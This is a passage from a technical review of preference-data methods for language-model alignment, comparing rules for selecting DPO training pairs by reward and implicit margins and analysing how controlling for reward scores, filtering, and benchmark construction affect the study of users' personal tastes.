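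The gain from sampling this many responses is modest. With 400 samples, the rule gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 49.1%, about four points more than the researchers' own max–min run with five samples. But it was only 0.9 points above the published result they compare against, 48.2%, which also used max–min pairs from five samples. The evidence against using the lowest-scoring of hundreds of responses as the rejected one is therefore stronger than the evidence for sampling hundreds.

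### Moderate margins, large margins and good chosen responses

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, recommend pairing responses whose scores differ by a moderate margin. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses from 0 to 9, then used DPO to train an 8B model separately on three equal-sized groups of pairs, divided by margin. Training on margins of 2 or 3 gave an average benchmark score 1.3 points higher than training on a margin of 1, and 5.4 points higher than training on margins of 4 or more.

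The quality of the chosen response mattered more than the margin. Among pairs with similar margins, those whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those where it scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. A pair scored 3 and 1 has the same margin as a pair of competent answers scored 9 and 7, but it teaches the model to prefer a bad answer to a terrible one. When He and colleagues added their recommendations to a full recipe one at a time, moderate margins raised the average by 0.5 points and high-scoring chosen responses raised it by another 1.4.

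A rule like "at least 8" is hard to use with a general reward model, because the model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. The rule works, at least roughly, with a judge that scores responses on a fixed scale. The judge also produced better pairs overall in this experiment. Chatbots trained on its labels scored 1.4 points higher on average than those trained on labels from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, even though that reward model scored much higher on RewardBench.

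In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) found that the margin between the chosen and rejected responses' ratings barely mattered. They studied Direct Nash Optimization, a form of iterative DPO in which a stronger model's answer, here GPT-4o's, competes with responses from the model being trained. GPT-4o also rated every candidate from 0 to 6. The chosen response needed a rating of at least 5, and the researchers varied the minimum margin. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 31.7% against GPT-4o before training.

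| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rates span only 2.4 points. Tsai and colleagues trained each version once, and the standard error of a raw win rate on this test is up to 1.9 points, so the small peak at a margin of 3 may well be due to chance. More surprisingly, 1,815 pairs did as well as 148,764, so most of the extra pairs evidently added very little.

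Part of the conflict with *AIR* arises because the two experiments group pairs differently. A minimum margin of 1 also includes every pair with a larger margin, so Tsai and colleagues never trained on small margins alone, and their results don't show whether those are harmful. The conflict over large margins looks real. Pairs with margins of at least 4 clearly did worse in *AIR* but caused no visible harm in Tsai and colleagues' experiment, though both experiments trained 8B Llama models with DPO on scores from a language model. One possible reason is that Tsai and colleagues required a high rating for every chosen response. Another is that the 17 models that supplied responses in *AIR* varied widely in ability, so a large margin could often mean that a strong model's answer was paired with a weak one's.

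*AIR* and *Finding the Sweet Spot* agree that pairs with nearly equal scores work poorly and that pairs with very different scores can too, but they disagree about how large a gap is too large. In *AIR*, the standard deviation of scores for a typical prompt was between 1.2 and 1.7 points, so a margin of 4 was roughly two to three standard deviations. The best pairs in *Finding the Sweet Spot* were four standard deviations apart, but those responses all came from a single model, so even a low-scoring response was a plausible output for that model.

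### Reward margins and implicit margins

Some papers that recommend small margins measure them with DPO's implicit reward instead of a reward model's scores. The implicit reward comes from the language model's own probabilities and rises as training makes a response more likely than it was under the starting model. The implicit margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. A pair in which one response is much better can have a large reward-model margin but a small implicit margin if the language model hasn't yet learned to favour the better response.

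Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins. Their reason is that each pair's effect on the model during training is proportional to σ(−m), where σ is now the logistic function and m is the implicit margin. σ(−m) is 0.5 at a margin of zero and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin changes it very little.

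The argument has two weaknesses. First, Qi and colleagues compute the margins with a separate model already trained with DPO, not with the model they then train. As Tsai and colleagues point out, a model that starts DPO as its own reference has an implicit margin of zero on every pair, so at first every pair gets the same weight. Second, the selection starts with the most negative margins, where the separate model favours the rejected response. Some of those pairs are difficult and informative, but others are probably mislabelled.

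The gains were small. On AlpacaEval 2, chatbots trained on the selected 10% of four datasets had length-controlled win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than chatbots trained on a random 10%. Each gain was smaller than the standard error of a win rate near 19% on this test, which is about 1.4 points, but all four favored the selected data.

Deng and colleagues do nearly the opposite and keep pairs where both margins are large. They report that training on 10% of UltraFeedback selected this way beat training on the full dataset by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2. The two margins correlated only weakly in their data, so using both can catch errors that one alone would miss. They also found that a pair with the maximum margin under one strong reward model can be nearly tied under another with a similar RewardBench score.

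In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) favor pairs with a large reward margin and a small implicit margin, ranking them by the size of the first minus the size of the second. The two margins are equal when DPO has fully learned a reward function, so the difference estimates how much the model still has to learn from a pair.

Ignoring the sign of the implicit margin protects this measure against some reward model errors. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margin of −5.5 would give 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and rank the mislabelled pair near the top. Subtracting the margin's absolute value gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Llama and Gemma models trained on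 the top 40% of pairs by this measure did better than those trained on the top 40% by either margin alone.

To compare all these rules, suppose the eight necklace answers have implicit rewards of 0.3 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.4 for C, 0.1 for D, 0.5 for E, −5.0 for F, 0.8 for G and 0.2 for H.

| Rule | Pair picked | Reward margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max–min | G over F | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Largest reward margin | G over F | 7.8 | 5.8 |
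| Both margins large (Deng and colleagues) | G over F | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Best of eight over worst of first five | G over B | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Large reward margin, small implicit margin (Huang and colleagues) | G over B | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Chosen at least 8, margin 2 to 3 (*AIR*) | G over H or G over D | 2.8 or 2.4 | 0.6 or 0.7 |
| Lowest implicit margin (Qi and colleagues) | D over B | 1.2 | −0.8 |

The first six rules all use G as the chosen response and differ only in the rejected one. Only the last rule produces a mediocre chosen response, because it doesn't use the reward margin.

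Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both use implicit margins to select 10% of UltraFeedback for DPO, but the former prefer large margins and the latter small ones. The evidence on UltraFeedback favours large margins, since the selection by Qi and colleagues only matched the full dataset's length-controlled win rate. However, the two teams trained different models and computed the implicit margins differently, so this isn't a direct test.

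### Which model wrote each response

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, built preference pairs without reward scores. They trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on code and maths. The chosen responses were correct answers from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. They varied only the source of the rejected responses, all of which failed a unit test or had the wrong final answer.

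Wrong answers from smaller models worked better than the trained model's own. On code, this held for all 18 combinations of trained model and smaller model. For a 14B model, replacing its own wrong answers with those of a 1B Llama model raised the success rate on new problems from 59.7% to 63.3%. The smaller models also needed 2 to 108 times less computation to produce the answers.

The suggested reason is that a model's own mistakes often share most of their content with the correct answer, which leaves DPO little to contrast. To test this, Cai and colleagues sampled eight wrong answers per prompt from each source and selected either those to which the model being trained assigned high probability or those to which it assigned low probability. They kept only prompts where the selected answers passed the same share of unit tests and had similar lengths. The low-probability answers worked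 better for every source, by up to 1.3 points.

Rejected responses still have to resemble real attempts. For three of the four model sizes, using random text of the same length as the rejected response was hardly better than continuing to train on the chosen answers. So for code, at least, the hardest pairs aren't the most useful, which is further evidence against selecting pairs by small implicit margins.

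Two other experiments suggest that rejecting a model's own answers in favour of a stronger model's works poorly. In *AIR*, this pairing averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, compared with 29.4 when the chosen and rejected responses each included answers from both models. *AIR* suggests this happens because DPO then suppresses everything the model tends to write. Tsai and colleagues found that always choosing GPT-4o's answer, whatever the ratings, cut the length-controlled win rate from 43.9% to 35.2%. The standard pipeline avoids this problem because the same model writes both responses.

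### Model judges may share the proxy's biases

The coding experiments by Cai and colleagues are unusual in using unit tests. Most of the other results come from AlpacaEval 2 and similar tests, where a language model is used to judge which answer is better. If the judge and the reward model both give higher scores to confident, tidy or detailed answers, a rule that selects for those features will look successful whether or not people would prefer the resulting answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects only for the bias toward longer answers.

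In *AIR*, the full recipe beat ordinary preference data by 8.7 points on Arena-Hard and 6.8 on WildBench, which both use model judges. It gained only 2.3 points on LiveBench and 1.6 on the Eurus suite, which mostly have checkable answers. This may be because preference training improves style and helpfulness more than maths and code, but a bias shared by the scorer and the judges would produce the same pattern.

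The risk is greatest in the Direct Nash Optimization experiments, where GPT-4o wrote some of the candidate responses, rated all of them, was an opponent in the final test and judged the result. The Llama model's answers also grew in the main run, from an average of 2,237 characters to 3,786, and the rating step did not control for length. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model sounding more like GPT-4o.

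Frick and colleagues used human votes to compare reward models, but they kept the pairing rule fixed. None of these experiments shows whether people would prefer a chatbot trained on pairs with moderate reward margins to one trained on pairs with large margins.

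## What does controlling for the score remove, and what does it keep?

To isolate a user's own taste, researchers match responses on the score or subtract it from a model of the user's choices. Both methods remove general quality and the tastes that most users share. They leave the user's departure from average taste, plus the score's errors with their sign reversed. If the score is too high for long answers, for example, a user with average taste will appear to dislike length.

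### The algebra for one pair

Take two responses to one prompt, and write every quantity as a gap, meaning the value for one response minus the value for the other. A user's utility gap, or how much more they like one response than the other, is

U = Q + T_u

where Q is the gap in general quality and T_u is the gap in how well the responses suit this user's taste. The gap in general reward scores is

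S = Q + T_avg + B

T_avg is the average of T_u over all users, which the reward model picks up because it learned from many people's choices. B is the reward model's bias on this pair, which covers anything else that moves the score, such as too much weight on length. Subtracting the score gives

U − S = T_u − T_avg − B

Matching keeps only pairs with S = 0. In those pairs, Q = −T_avg − B, so the user's gap is again U = T_u − T_avg − B.

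In the earlier necklace example, users on average preferred the long answer by 0.4, and one user's own taste shifted that gap by −1.2, to −0.8. If the score is unbiased, subtracting the score gap from this user's gap gives −0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2, which is the user's departure from the average. If the reward model over-rewards length by 1 on this pair, the score gap becomes 1.4 and the result is −0.8 − 1.4 = −2.2. With the same biased score, a user of average taste, whose true departure is zero, gets 0.4 − 1.4 = −1 and appears to dislike length.

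Matching answers by score creates the same illusion. If the reward model gives longer answers an undeserved extra point, a longer answer that ties with a shorter one must be a point worse in other ways. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user of average taste picks the shorter answer in 73% of such pairs. Anyone who takes equal scores to mean equal quality will wrongly conclude that the user likes short answers. The same happens if the reward model accurately reflects its raters' preferences but those raters liked length a point more than the users under study do.

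### How much of the quality difference remains

Matching on the score removes quality differences only to the extent that the score measures quality. Suppose that the quality gap and the score gap follow a joint normal distribution across pairs, with correlation r. Among pairs with matched scores, 1 − r² of the variance in the quality gap remains. That is 51% at r = 0.7 and 19% at r = 0.9, and getting below 10% requires a correlation of about 0.95.

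Under the same assumption, the two gaps have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 75% at r = 0.7. So a score that picks the better response in 75% of pairs still leaves half of the quality variance in the matched pairs. Agreement on 80% of pairs would correspond to a correlation of 0.81 and leave 35% of the variance. The best open reward models agree with ordinary users' votes slightly less often than that, but this is only a rough guide, since votes reflect noise and taste as well as quality.

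The correlation also varies with the kind of prompt. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A small, popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 on prompts with several acceptable answers. If we use these figures as r, matching leaves 36% of the variance in average preference on the single-answer prompts and 68% on the others, which are unfortunately also the natural place to study taste.

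The quality differences that remain after matching can easily outweigh differences in taste. Suppose personal taste has a quarter of the variance of quality and is independent of everything else. In matched pairs, taste then accounts for only a third of the variance in users' utility gaps at r = 0.7, and 57% at r = 0.9.

### Subtraction needs the right scale

Matching and subtraction leave the same expression, but the errors in it differ in size. If the score gap is the quality gap plus independent error, a correlation r of 0.7 between the two gaps means that the error's variance is 1.04 times that of the quality gap. Subtraction leaves all of this error, so it adds slightly more unwanted variance than it removes. In matched pairs, the scores are equal, so a quality difference must exactly offset any error. This makes large errors rare and reduces the unwanted variance to 51% of the quality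 gap's variance. Subtracting only a fraction r² of the score, here 0.49, achieves the same reduction.

The scores may also be on the wrong scale. If a reward model doubles every quality gap, subtraction leaves Q − 2Q = −Q, and the user appears to prefer worse answers. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same best response. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-N sampling, and for exact matching because equal scores stay equal, but subtraction also requires the right scale.

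These errors matter less if the system later adds the score back. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in FABLE, a small program that decides how an AI agent should behave toward a particular user, such as whether to check information first and how much to explain. The designers give every action a fixed reference score, which is a default value minus a cost. After each interaction, FABLE subtracts the reference score from the user's feedback and learns only the remainder. To choose its next action, it adds the reference score back to the learned remainder. If the reference score for guided explanations is 0.2 too high, the learned remainder will settle 0.2 too low and the sum will be correct, as long as the features FABLE uses can express the error.

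The remainder is therefore a good correction but a poor description of the user. FABLE can optionally write a learned preference into the agent's stored information once the evidence is strong enough, and this step could record an error in the reference as the user's preference.

In customer-service tasks with simulated users, FABLE scored 0.72 out of 1 for matching the user's preferred level of detail, compared with 0.46 for the reference score alone. None of the comparisons left out only the subtraction of the default value, so they don't show whether that step helped.

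A different weakness of matching is that it hides how much a user cares about whatever the score measures. Suppose responses differ only in accuracy and length, and the score is twice the accuracy plus the length. In every matched pair, one response is more accurate by some amount and shorter by twice that amount. A user who weights accuracy and length at 4 and 2 is indifferent between the two responses, and so is a user who cares about neither. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Missing Coefficients*, that choices give no direct information about a user's weights in directions along which the compared responses never differ.

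### Keeping only the pairs where the user and the score disagree

Two other operations select pairs according to whether the user's choice agrees with the score. They keep quite different things.

| Operation | General quality | Shared taste | Personal taste | Proxy's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the scores | Goes, as far as the score measures it | Goes | Stays | Enters with its sign reversed |
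| Subtract the score | Goes, if the scale is right | Goes | Stays | Enters with its sign reversed |
| Keep only disagreements | Tends to reverse | Tends to reverse | Stays where it outweighs the score gap | Enters with its sign reversed |
| Keep only large margins | Stays | Stays | Goes where it contradicts the score | Stays |

Keeping only the pairs where a user disagrees with the score removes choices that the score already predicts, which are weak evidence of what makes that user different. But the remaining disagreements can come from the user's taste, a careless label or an error in the score. Suppose each of these causes 10 disagreements per 100 pairs, without overlap. The filter keeps 30 pairs, and a third of them reflect taste. Halving the score's errors raises that share to only 40%. The filter also misses any taste too weak to reverse the score's ranking.

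In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) tried this filter on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot responses. They trained a separate version of a general reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Canada. The table shows average accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Training pairs | All test pairs | Test pairs where people disagreed with the original score |
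|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All pairs from the country | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only disagreements | 46.9% | 63.0% |

A model that simply reversed the original score would get 100% on this test, so the 63.0% is not proof that the model learned national tastes. The country results imply that the model trained on disagreements was right on only about 36% of the pairs where people had agreed with the original score, so it had evidently learned, in part, to prefer responses the score ranked lower. On all pairs, a larger reward model's accuracy fell even further, to 39.1%.

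Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements are annotator errors, and they don't claim that the selected pairs capture authentic cultural values. They give a pair less weight the more strongly the score contradicts its label, since such labels are more likely to be mistakes. With this weighting and a filter that kept 58% of the pairs, average accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same size. But the weighting also reduces the influence of any strong taste that few people share.

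Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't separate taste from carelessness. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous choices between two responses. An even split could come from people choosing at random, from two camps with firm opposite views, or from people who see no difference but have to pick something. Asking the same people twice does separate lasting disagreement from the rest. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, then

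P(two different raters disagree) − P(one rater gives two different answers) = τ/2

where τ is the variance between raters in their average answer. In a large population that splits 60–40 over the necklace answers, two random raters disagree 48% of the time. If every rater would repeat their own choice, the difference is 0.48 and the disagreement is entirely lasting. If instead every rater picks the long answer with a 60% chance each time, they contradict themselves 48% of the time as well, so the difference is zero.

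This test detects careless labels but not consistent mistakes. A rater who always believes the same false claim seems to have a lasting preference, and one who remembers their earlier answer seems more consistent than they are. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data.

### Large margins and flipped labels delete minority taste

Keeping only pairs with large reward margins makes sense for producing training pairs, but not for studying taste. In the example with 30 disagreements per 100 pairs, requiring the chosen response to score higher removes all 30, including the 10 that reflect taste. Flipping all 30 labels instead would correct 10 careless labels and spoil 20 good ones. Developers usually flip only the pairs with the most negative margins, which is better if careless labels are concentrated there.

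The filter can also distort the next reward model. If 100 people choose between the necklace answers and 60 pick the long one, the filter deletes the 40 votes for the short one. The remaining votes are unanimous, and the Bradley–Terry loss on unanimous votes keeps falling as the score gap widens, so a reward model trained on them would learn that nearly everyone prefers the long answer.

Whether flipping labels looks like an improvement depends on whose labels count as correct. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF to find suspicious labels, then compared models trained with and without those labels flipped. The uncorrected model did better on held-out human labels, while the corrected ones did better overall once labels from GPT-4 were included. Wang and colleagues say the uncorrected model had overfitted to noise. But a model can't predict purely random mistakes on pairs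 it has never seen, so the uncorrected model must have learned something systematic about the raters that GPT-4 doesn't share, which could be a bad habit or a real preference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters judged half of HH-RLHF on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. A label that looks wrong by one standard may be right by the other.

*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, openly counts both mistakes and honest differences of opinion as "minority preferences", and its method corrects for both in favour of the general public's view. This is reasonable for a model that has to please the general public, but not for one that has to learn what individuals want.

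### A pooled score need not equal average utility

The algebra above assumes that the score contains the average of users' tastes. That assumption can fail even with unlimited data and a reward model that has no bias toward length or style.

Suppose 60 users prefer the long necklace answer by 1 point of utility, 40 prefer the short one by 5 points, and each user always votes for the answer they prefer. Average utility favours the short answer by 1.4 points, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. But the reward model is trained only on the votes, which are 60 to 40, so it scores the long answer about 0.41 higher, as it did with the ten raters. The votes and the score would be the same if the 40 users preferred the short answer by 500 points.

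The bias term B has to account for the difference, which is 0.41 + 1.4 = 1.81. Users' departures from the average should average zero, but subtracting this score makes them average −1.81.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. In this example, the hidden context is how strongly each user feels. Pooled training gets the ranking right if users' deviations from average utility are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for each one. Disagreement is then symmetric around the average, unlike in the example, where the smaller group feels much more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't treat average utility as obviously better.

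The problem is slightly smaller when users choose inconsistently. If everyone in the example chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the 60 mild users would pick the long answer only 73% of the time, while the other 40 would pick the short one 99% of the time. The long answer would get 44% of the votes and the score gap would be −0.24, which has the right sign but is still far from −1.4.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of users who each follow a different Bradley–Terry model. In one example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium-length ones. The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but a single model trained on all users' preferences ranks it first. If a score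 had this error but was otherwise sound, matching on it would pair the medium summary with responses that users on average like better.

In theory, the loss from pooling has no upper limit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a series of cases with more and more responses, in which RLHF picks a response whose average utility approaches zero while that of the best response stays at one third. The cases are deliberately extreme, so they don't show how large the loss usually is.

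Knowing which labels came from the same person helps here too. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only two labelled pairs from each user.

### When the control is legitimate

Controlling for the score works best when researchers compare users with each other on the same pairs. The difference between the residual preferences of users 1 and 2 is

(T_1 − T_avg − B) − (T_2 − T_avg − B) = T_1 − T_2

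The proxy's bias cancels, and so does any error from pooling. The users' raw utility gaps also differ by T_1 − T_2, so the comparison doesn't strictly need a score. But researchers observe choices rather than utilities, and if one response is far better, both users will choose it whatever their tastes. Matching helps by selecting pairs close enough for taste to decide the choice.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues shows that such a comparison can be convincing, although it matched on length and readability instead of a reward score. They personalised a story-writing model for two users simulated by a language model, a children's librarian and a literary magazine's fiction editor. Each user preferred the stories written for them, but the librarian might just have liked shorter or easier stories.

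Shen and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of stories whose word counts differed by at most 10% of their average length. The librarian's model won 54 of 55 of these comparisons when the librarian judged them and 5 of 49 when the editor did. When the stories also had to be within one school grade of each other in reading difficulty, it won 33 of 33 with the librarian judging and 3 of 34 with the editor judging. A general bias toward either model's stories couldn't explain this reversal, because it would shift both judges' choices in the same direction.

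But the matched pairs are an unusual subset. The test had 500 prompts, and only about 50 of the story pairs both matched on length and got a clear verdict. Shen and colleagues say that matching doesn't identify what the effect would be with length removed. The judges were also following written descriptions of what to like, so the reversal demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how much real readers differ.

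With many users, researchers can also check the score by averaging the residuals for each trait across users. If the average user appears to dislike length by 1, the likely causes are a bias in the score, an error from pooling, or raters whose tastes differed from the users'. Subtracting this average corrects for all three. Eldagla and colleagues fit the weights for the average to people's choices instead of relying on a ready-made score.

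Controlling for the score is wrong for any question about shared taste. A researcher who wants to know whether people like tidy headings can't subtract a score that already rewards them, because a user who likes headings as much as everyone else will appear to have no opinion. For the same reason, an assistant needs to be trained on the general score as well as the residual preference. Training on the residual alone wouldn't reward it for giving that user headings, or even correct answers.

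Controlling for the score can also misclassify a need as a personal preference. In the college admissions example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a low-income student who prefers a response that mentions the Pell Grant will have a large residual in favour of that response. The method treats this residual as personal preference, although the information about the grant may be what makes the response good for that student.

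## Do datasets that try to hold quality constant succeed?

Several datasets aim to pair responses that differ in how well they suit a particular user but not in general quality. If a dataset achieved this, a model that knows nothing about the user would pick the chosen response only about half the time. On two of the main datasets, the best such models pick it 71% and 76% of the time. The responses must therefore still differ in something other than how well they suit the user, which could be general quality, shared taste or a trace of how the researchers made the pairs.

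### Filtering real choices

One approach starts with choices that real users made and discards those that probably reveal little about taste. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) did this in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* to test their method, SynthesizeMe. In this method, a language model guesses why a user made their past choices, writes a short description of the user, and uses it to predict later choices. The test set, PersonalRewardBench, draws on Chatbot Arena and on PRISM, whose users rated each response from 1 to 100. They turned the PRISM ratings into pairs and dropped those with a difference of less than 10%. Three filters then removed most of the data.

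| After this step | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Keep users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Keep pairs that leave room for taste | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Quality filter | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The second filter uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether two reasonable people could disagree about which response is better. Its instructions exclude questions with a single correct answer and pairs in which a response is wrong or incoherent. Its output matched the researchers' hand labels 83% of the time.

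The quality filter uses disagreement between language models as a sign that two responses are about equally good. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judge each pair twice, once in each order. If all five agree, the filter removes the pair, on the reasoning that one response is probably nonsense. Picking the other response would reveal nothing about a user's taste, and a user who picked the nonsense probably did so by accident or to cause trouble.

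It's unclear whether the filter removes every pair on which the judges are unanimous. Ryan and colleagues describe the removed pairs as "100% accurate", which suggests that the judges all agreed with the user, but also as "too obvious or adversarial", which suggests that the filter also removes pairs where they all contradicted the user. If a user prefers short answers and all five judges favour long ones, removing unanimous contradictions deletes the clearest evidence of that user's taste. But keeping them also keeps careless clicks, and the chosen response will often be the worse one.

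The filter makes mistakes in both directions. It removed the prompt "Name films like the video game Factorio", on which tastes differ. One response may have been much better, or the five judges may share a taste. The filter can also keep a pair that differs in quality, because judges can disagree when only some of them notice a factual error.

The filtering removed most of the differences between responses that the language models could detect, but not what people's choices have in common. Llama models acting as judges, with no information about the user, picked the chosen response in only 54–57% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 52–54% of the PRISM pairs. Ryan and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on the unfiltered choices from the same two datasets. These models also had no information about the user, but they picked the chosen response 68–71% of the time on Chatbot Arena and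 62–64% on PRISM.

The Chatbot Arena figures have a margin of error of about 5 points, and the training data included earlier choices by the test users, although the reward models had no information about who made each choice. Neither issue seems likely to explain a gap of more than 10 points over the judges on Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 68% there without user information or extra training, though Ryan and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it on this public data.

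### Writing pairs that differ only in fit

Researchers have more control if they instead write both responses themselves. *Personalized RewardBench*, a separate dataset despite the similar name, has 2,830 pairs on arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question is from a different user and comes with a list of about five things the user wants the answer to cover.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each question. The prompt for the chosen answer presented the list as what the user expects to see. The prompt for the rejected answer presented the same list as what the user does not expect to see, with an instruction to avoid it. Both prompts included earlier posts by the user and limited the answer to 100 words. The rejected answer therefore doesn't come from a weaker model or contain a deliberately inserted error.

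Five annotators split the answers between them and rated each one from 1 to 5. When an annotator found a problem, the researchers regenerated the answer using their notes. This happened for 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The table gives the average ratings, with the chosen answers first.

| Topic | Pairs | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | User's own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
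| Arts | 767 | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 |
| Lifestyle | 989 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 |
| Society | 1,074 | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

*Personalized RewardBench* concludes that the chosen and rejected answers are both of high general quality and differ mainly in personal fit. Fit is the largest difference, at about 3.4 points, but the rejected answers are also 0.27 to 0.67 points worse on every measure of general quality. Gaps of that size can determine which answer is preferred in many pairs.

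In the society questions, the average helpfulness gap between chosen and rejected answers is 0.67 points, and the chosen answers almost always get a 5. If every rejected answer that falls short does so by one point, the chosen answer has the higher rating in about 67% of pairs. A judge who looked only at helpfulness, and guessed when the ratings were equal, would then be right about 84% of the time. If the rejected answers instead fall short by the maximum of four points, the ratings differ in only 17% of pairs and the judge would be right 58% of the time. We can't tell from the averages where in that range the judge's accuracy falls.

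Reward models and chatbots that see only the question and the two answers do well within this range. Gemini 3 Flash gets 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. On society, the reward model internlm2-7b gets 75.0% and the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 gets 71.9%.

### Why models do so well without knowing the user

*Personalized RewardBench* attributes these results to an overlap between what individual users want and what people generally value, such as clear structure and practical advice. Its example is a PhD student who has become bored and asks whether to tell their supervisor. "Communication with Supervisor" is on the student's list. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer suggests shifting the research toward the student's newer interests but never says whether to tell the supervisor.

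The paper presents both answers as sound, high-quality advice, but the rejected one is less relevant for nearly everyone, because anyone who asked that question would want an answer to it. Whenever the list contains something most people would want, telling a model to avoid it lowers the general quality of the rejected answer.

If the rated quality gaps fully explained the models' performance, models would do best on the topics with the largest gaps, but they don't. Arts has larger gaps than lifestyle on all three measures of general quality, yet the 17 models tested without further training average 64% on arts and 69% on both lifestyle and society. Three topics are too few to be sure, but the models are probably also using differences that the ratings don't capture.

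The ratings may also be unreliable. The paper doesn't report how well the annotators agreed. They also rated general quality with the user's criteria in front of them, so they may have marked down an answer that ignored those criteria on every measure. The factuality ratings hint at this, because the rejected answers scored 0.27 to 0.39 points lower even though leaving out a topic shouldn't make an answer less accurate. The real gap in general quality could be smaller than the table shows. The models' accuracy is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the annotators.

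Writing style is another possible shortcut. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the benchmark using only how often an answer used each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". It was 61–65% accurate, and a classifier using features such as sentence length and punctuation did about as well. If the answers differed only in how well they suit a user, a classifier shouldn't be able to tell them apart by their function words at all. The researchers nevertheless say the results rule out a stylistic shortcut, since neither classifier exceeded 65%.

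General reward models don't seem to rely much on wording, though. When another language model paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. Paraphrasing changes an answer's style but doesn't add missing content, so this result fits the explanation that rejected answers tend to leave out things most readers want.

With the user's list, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rises to 98–99%. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences. This goes too far, because the researchers built the pairs from the same lists, so a model with the list only needs to check which answer covers it. It would score just as high if all users wanted every item on the list. Some of the 20 points must reflect personal preference, but some may come from differences in general quality that models miss without the list.

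### Answers written with and without a persona

The 8,298 test pairs in *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combine helpfulness and personal fit. Nine raters read a description of an invented person, or persona, and picked the answer that was most helpful and best suited to that person. Some of the weaker answers came from a model prompted to make an answer less personalised or less helpful. Raters could therefore have chosen an answer for either its helpfulness or its fit.

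Tao and colleagues used a reward model that predicts the five HelpSteer2 ratings to measure how much the answers in each pair still differed in general quality. Half of the test uses questions written for a particular persona, and the other half uses general questions. The chosen answer had the higher predicted helpfulness in 70% of pairs in the persona half and 73% in the general half.

The imbalance between chosen and rejected answers is larger for length. Each easy pair contains the answer raters preferred and one that is generic or doesn't fit the persona. In these pairs, the chosen answer had the higher predicted verbosity 84% of the time for persona questions and 82% for general ones. The paper doesn't specify whether the reward model saw the persona, so the helpfulness predictions may partly reflect personal fit, but that is a less plausible explanation for the verbosity results.

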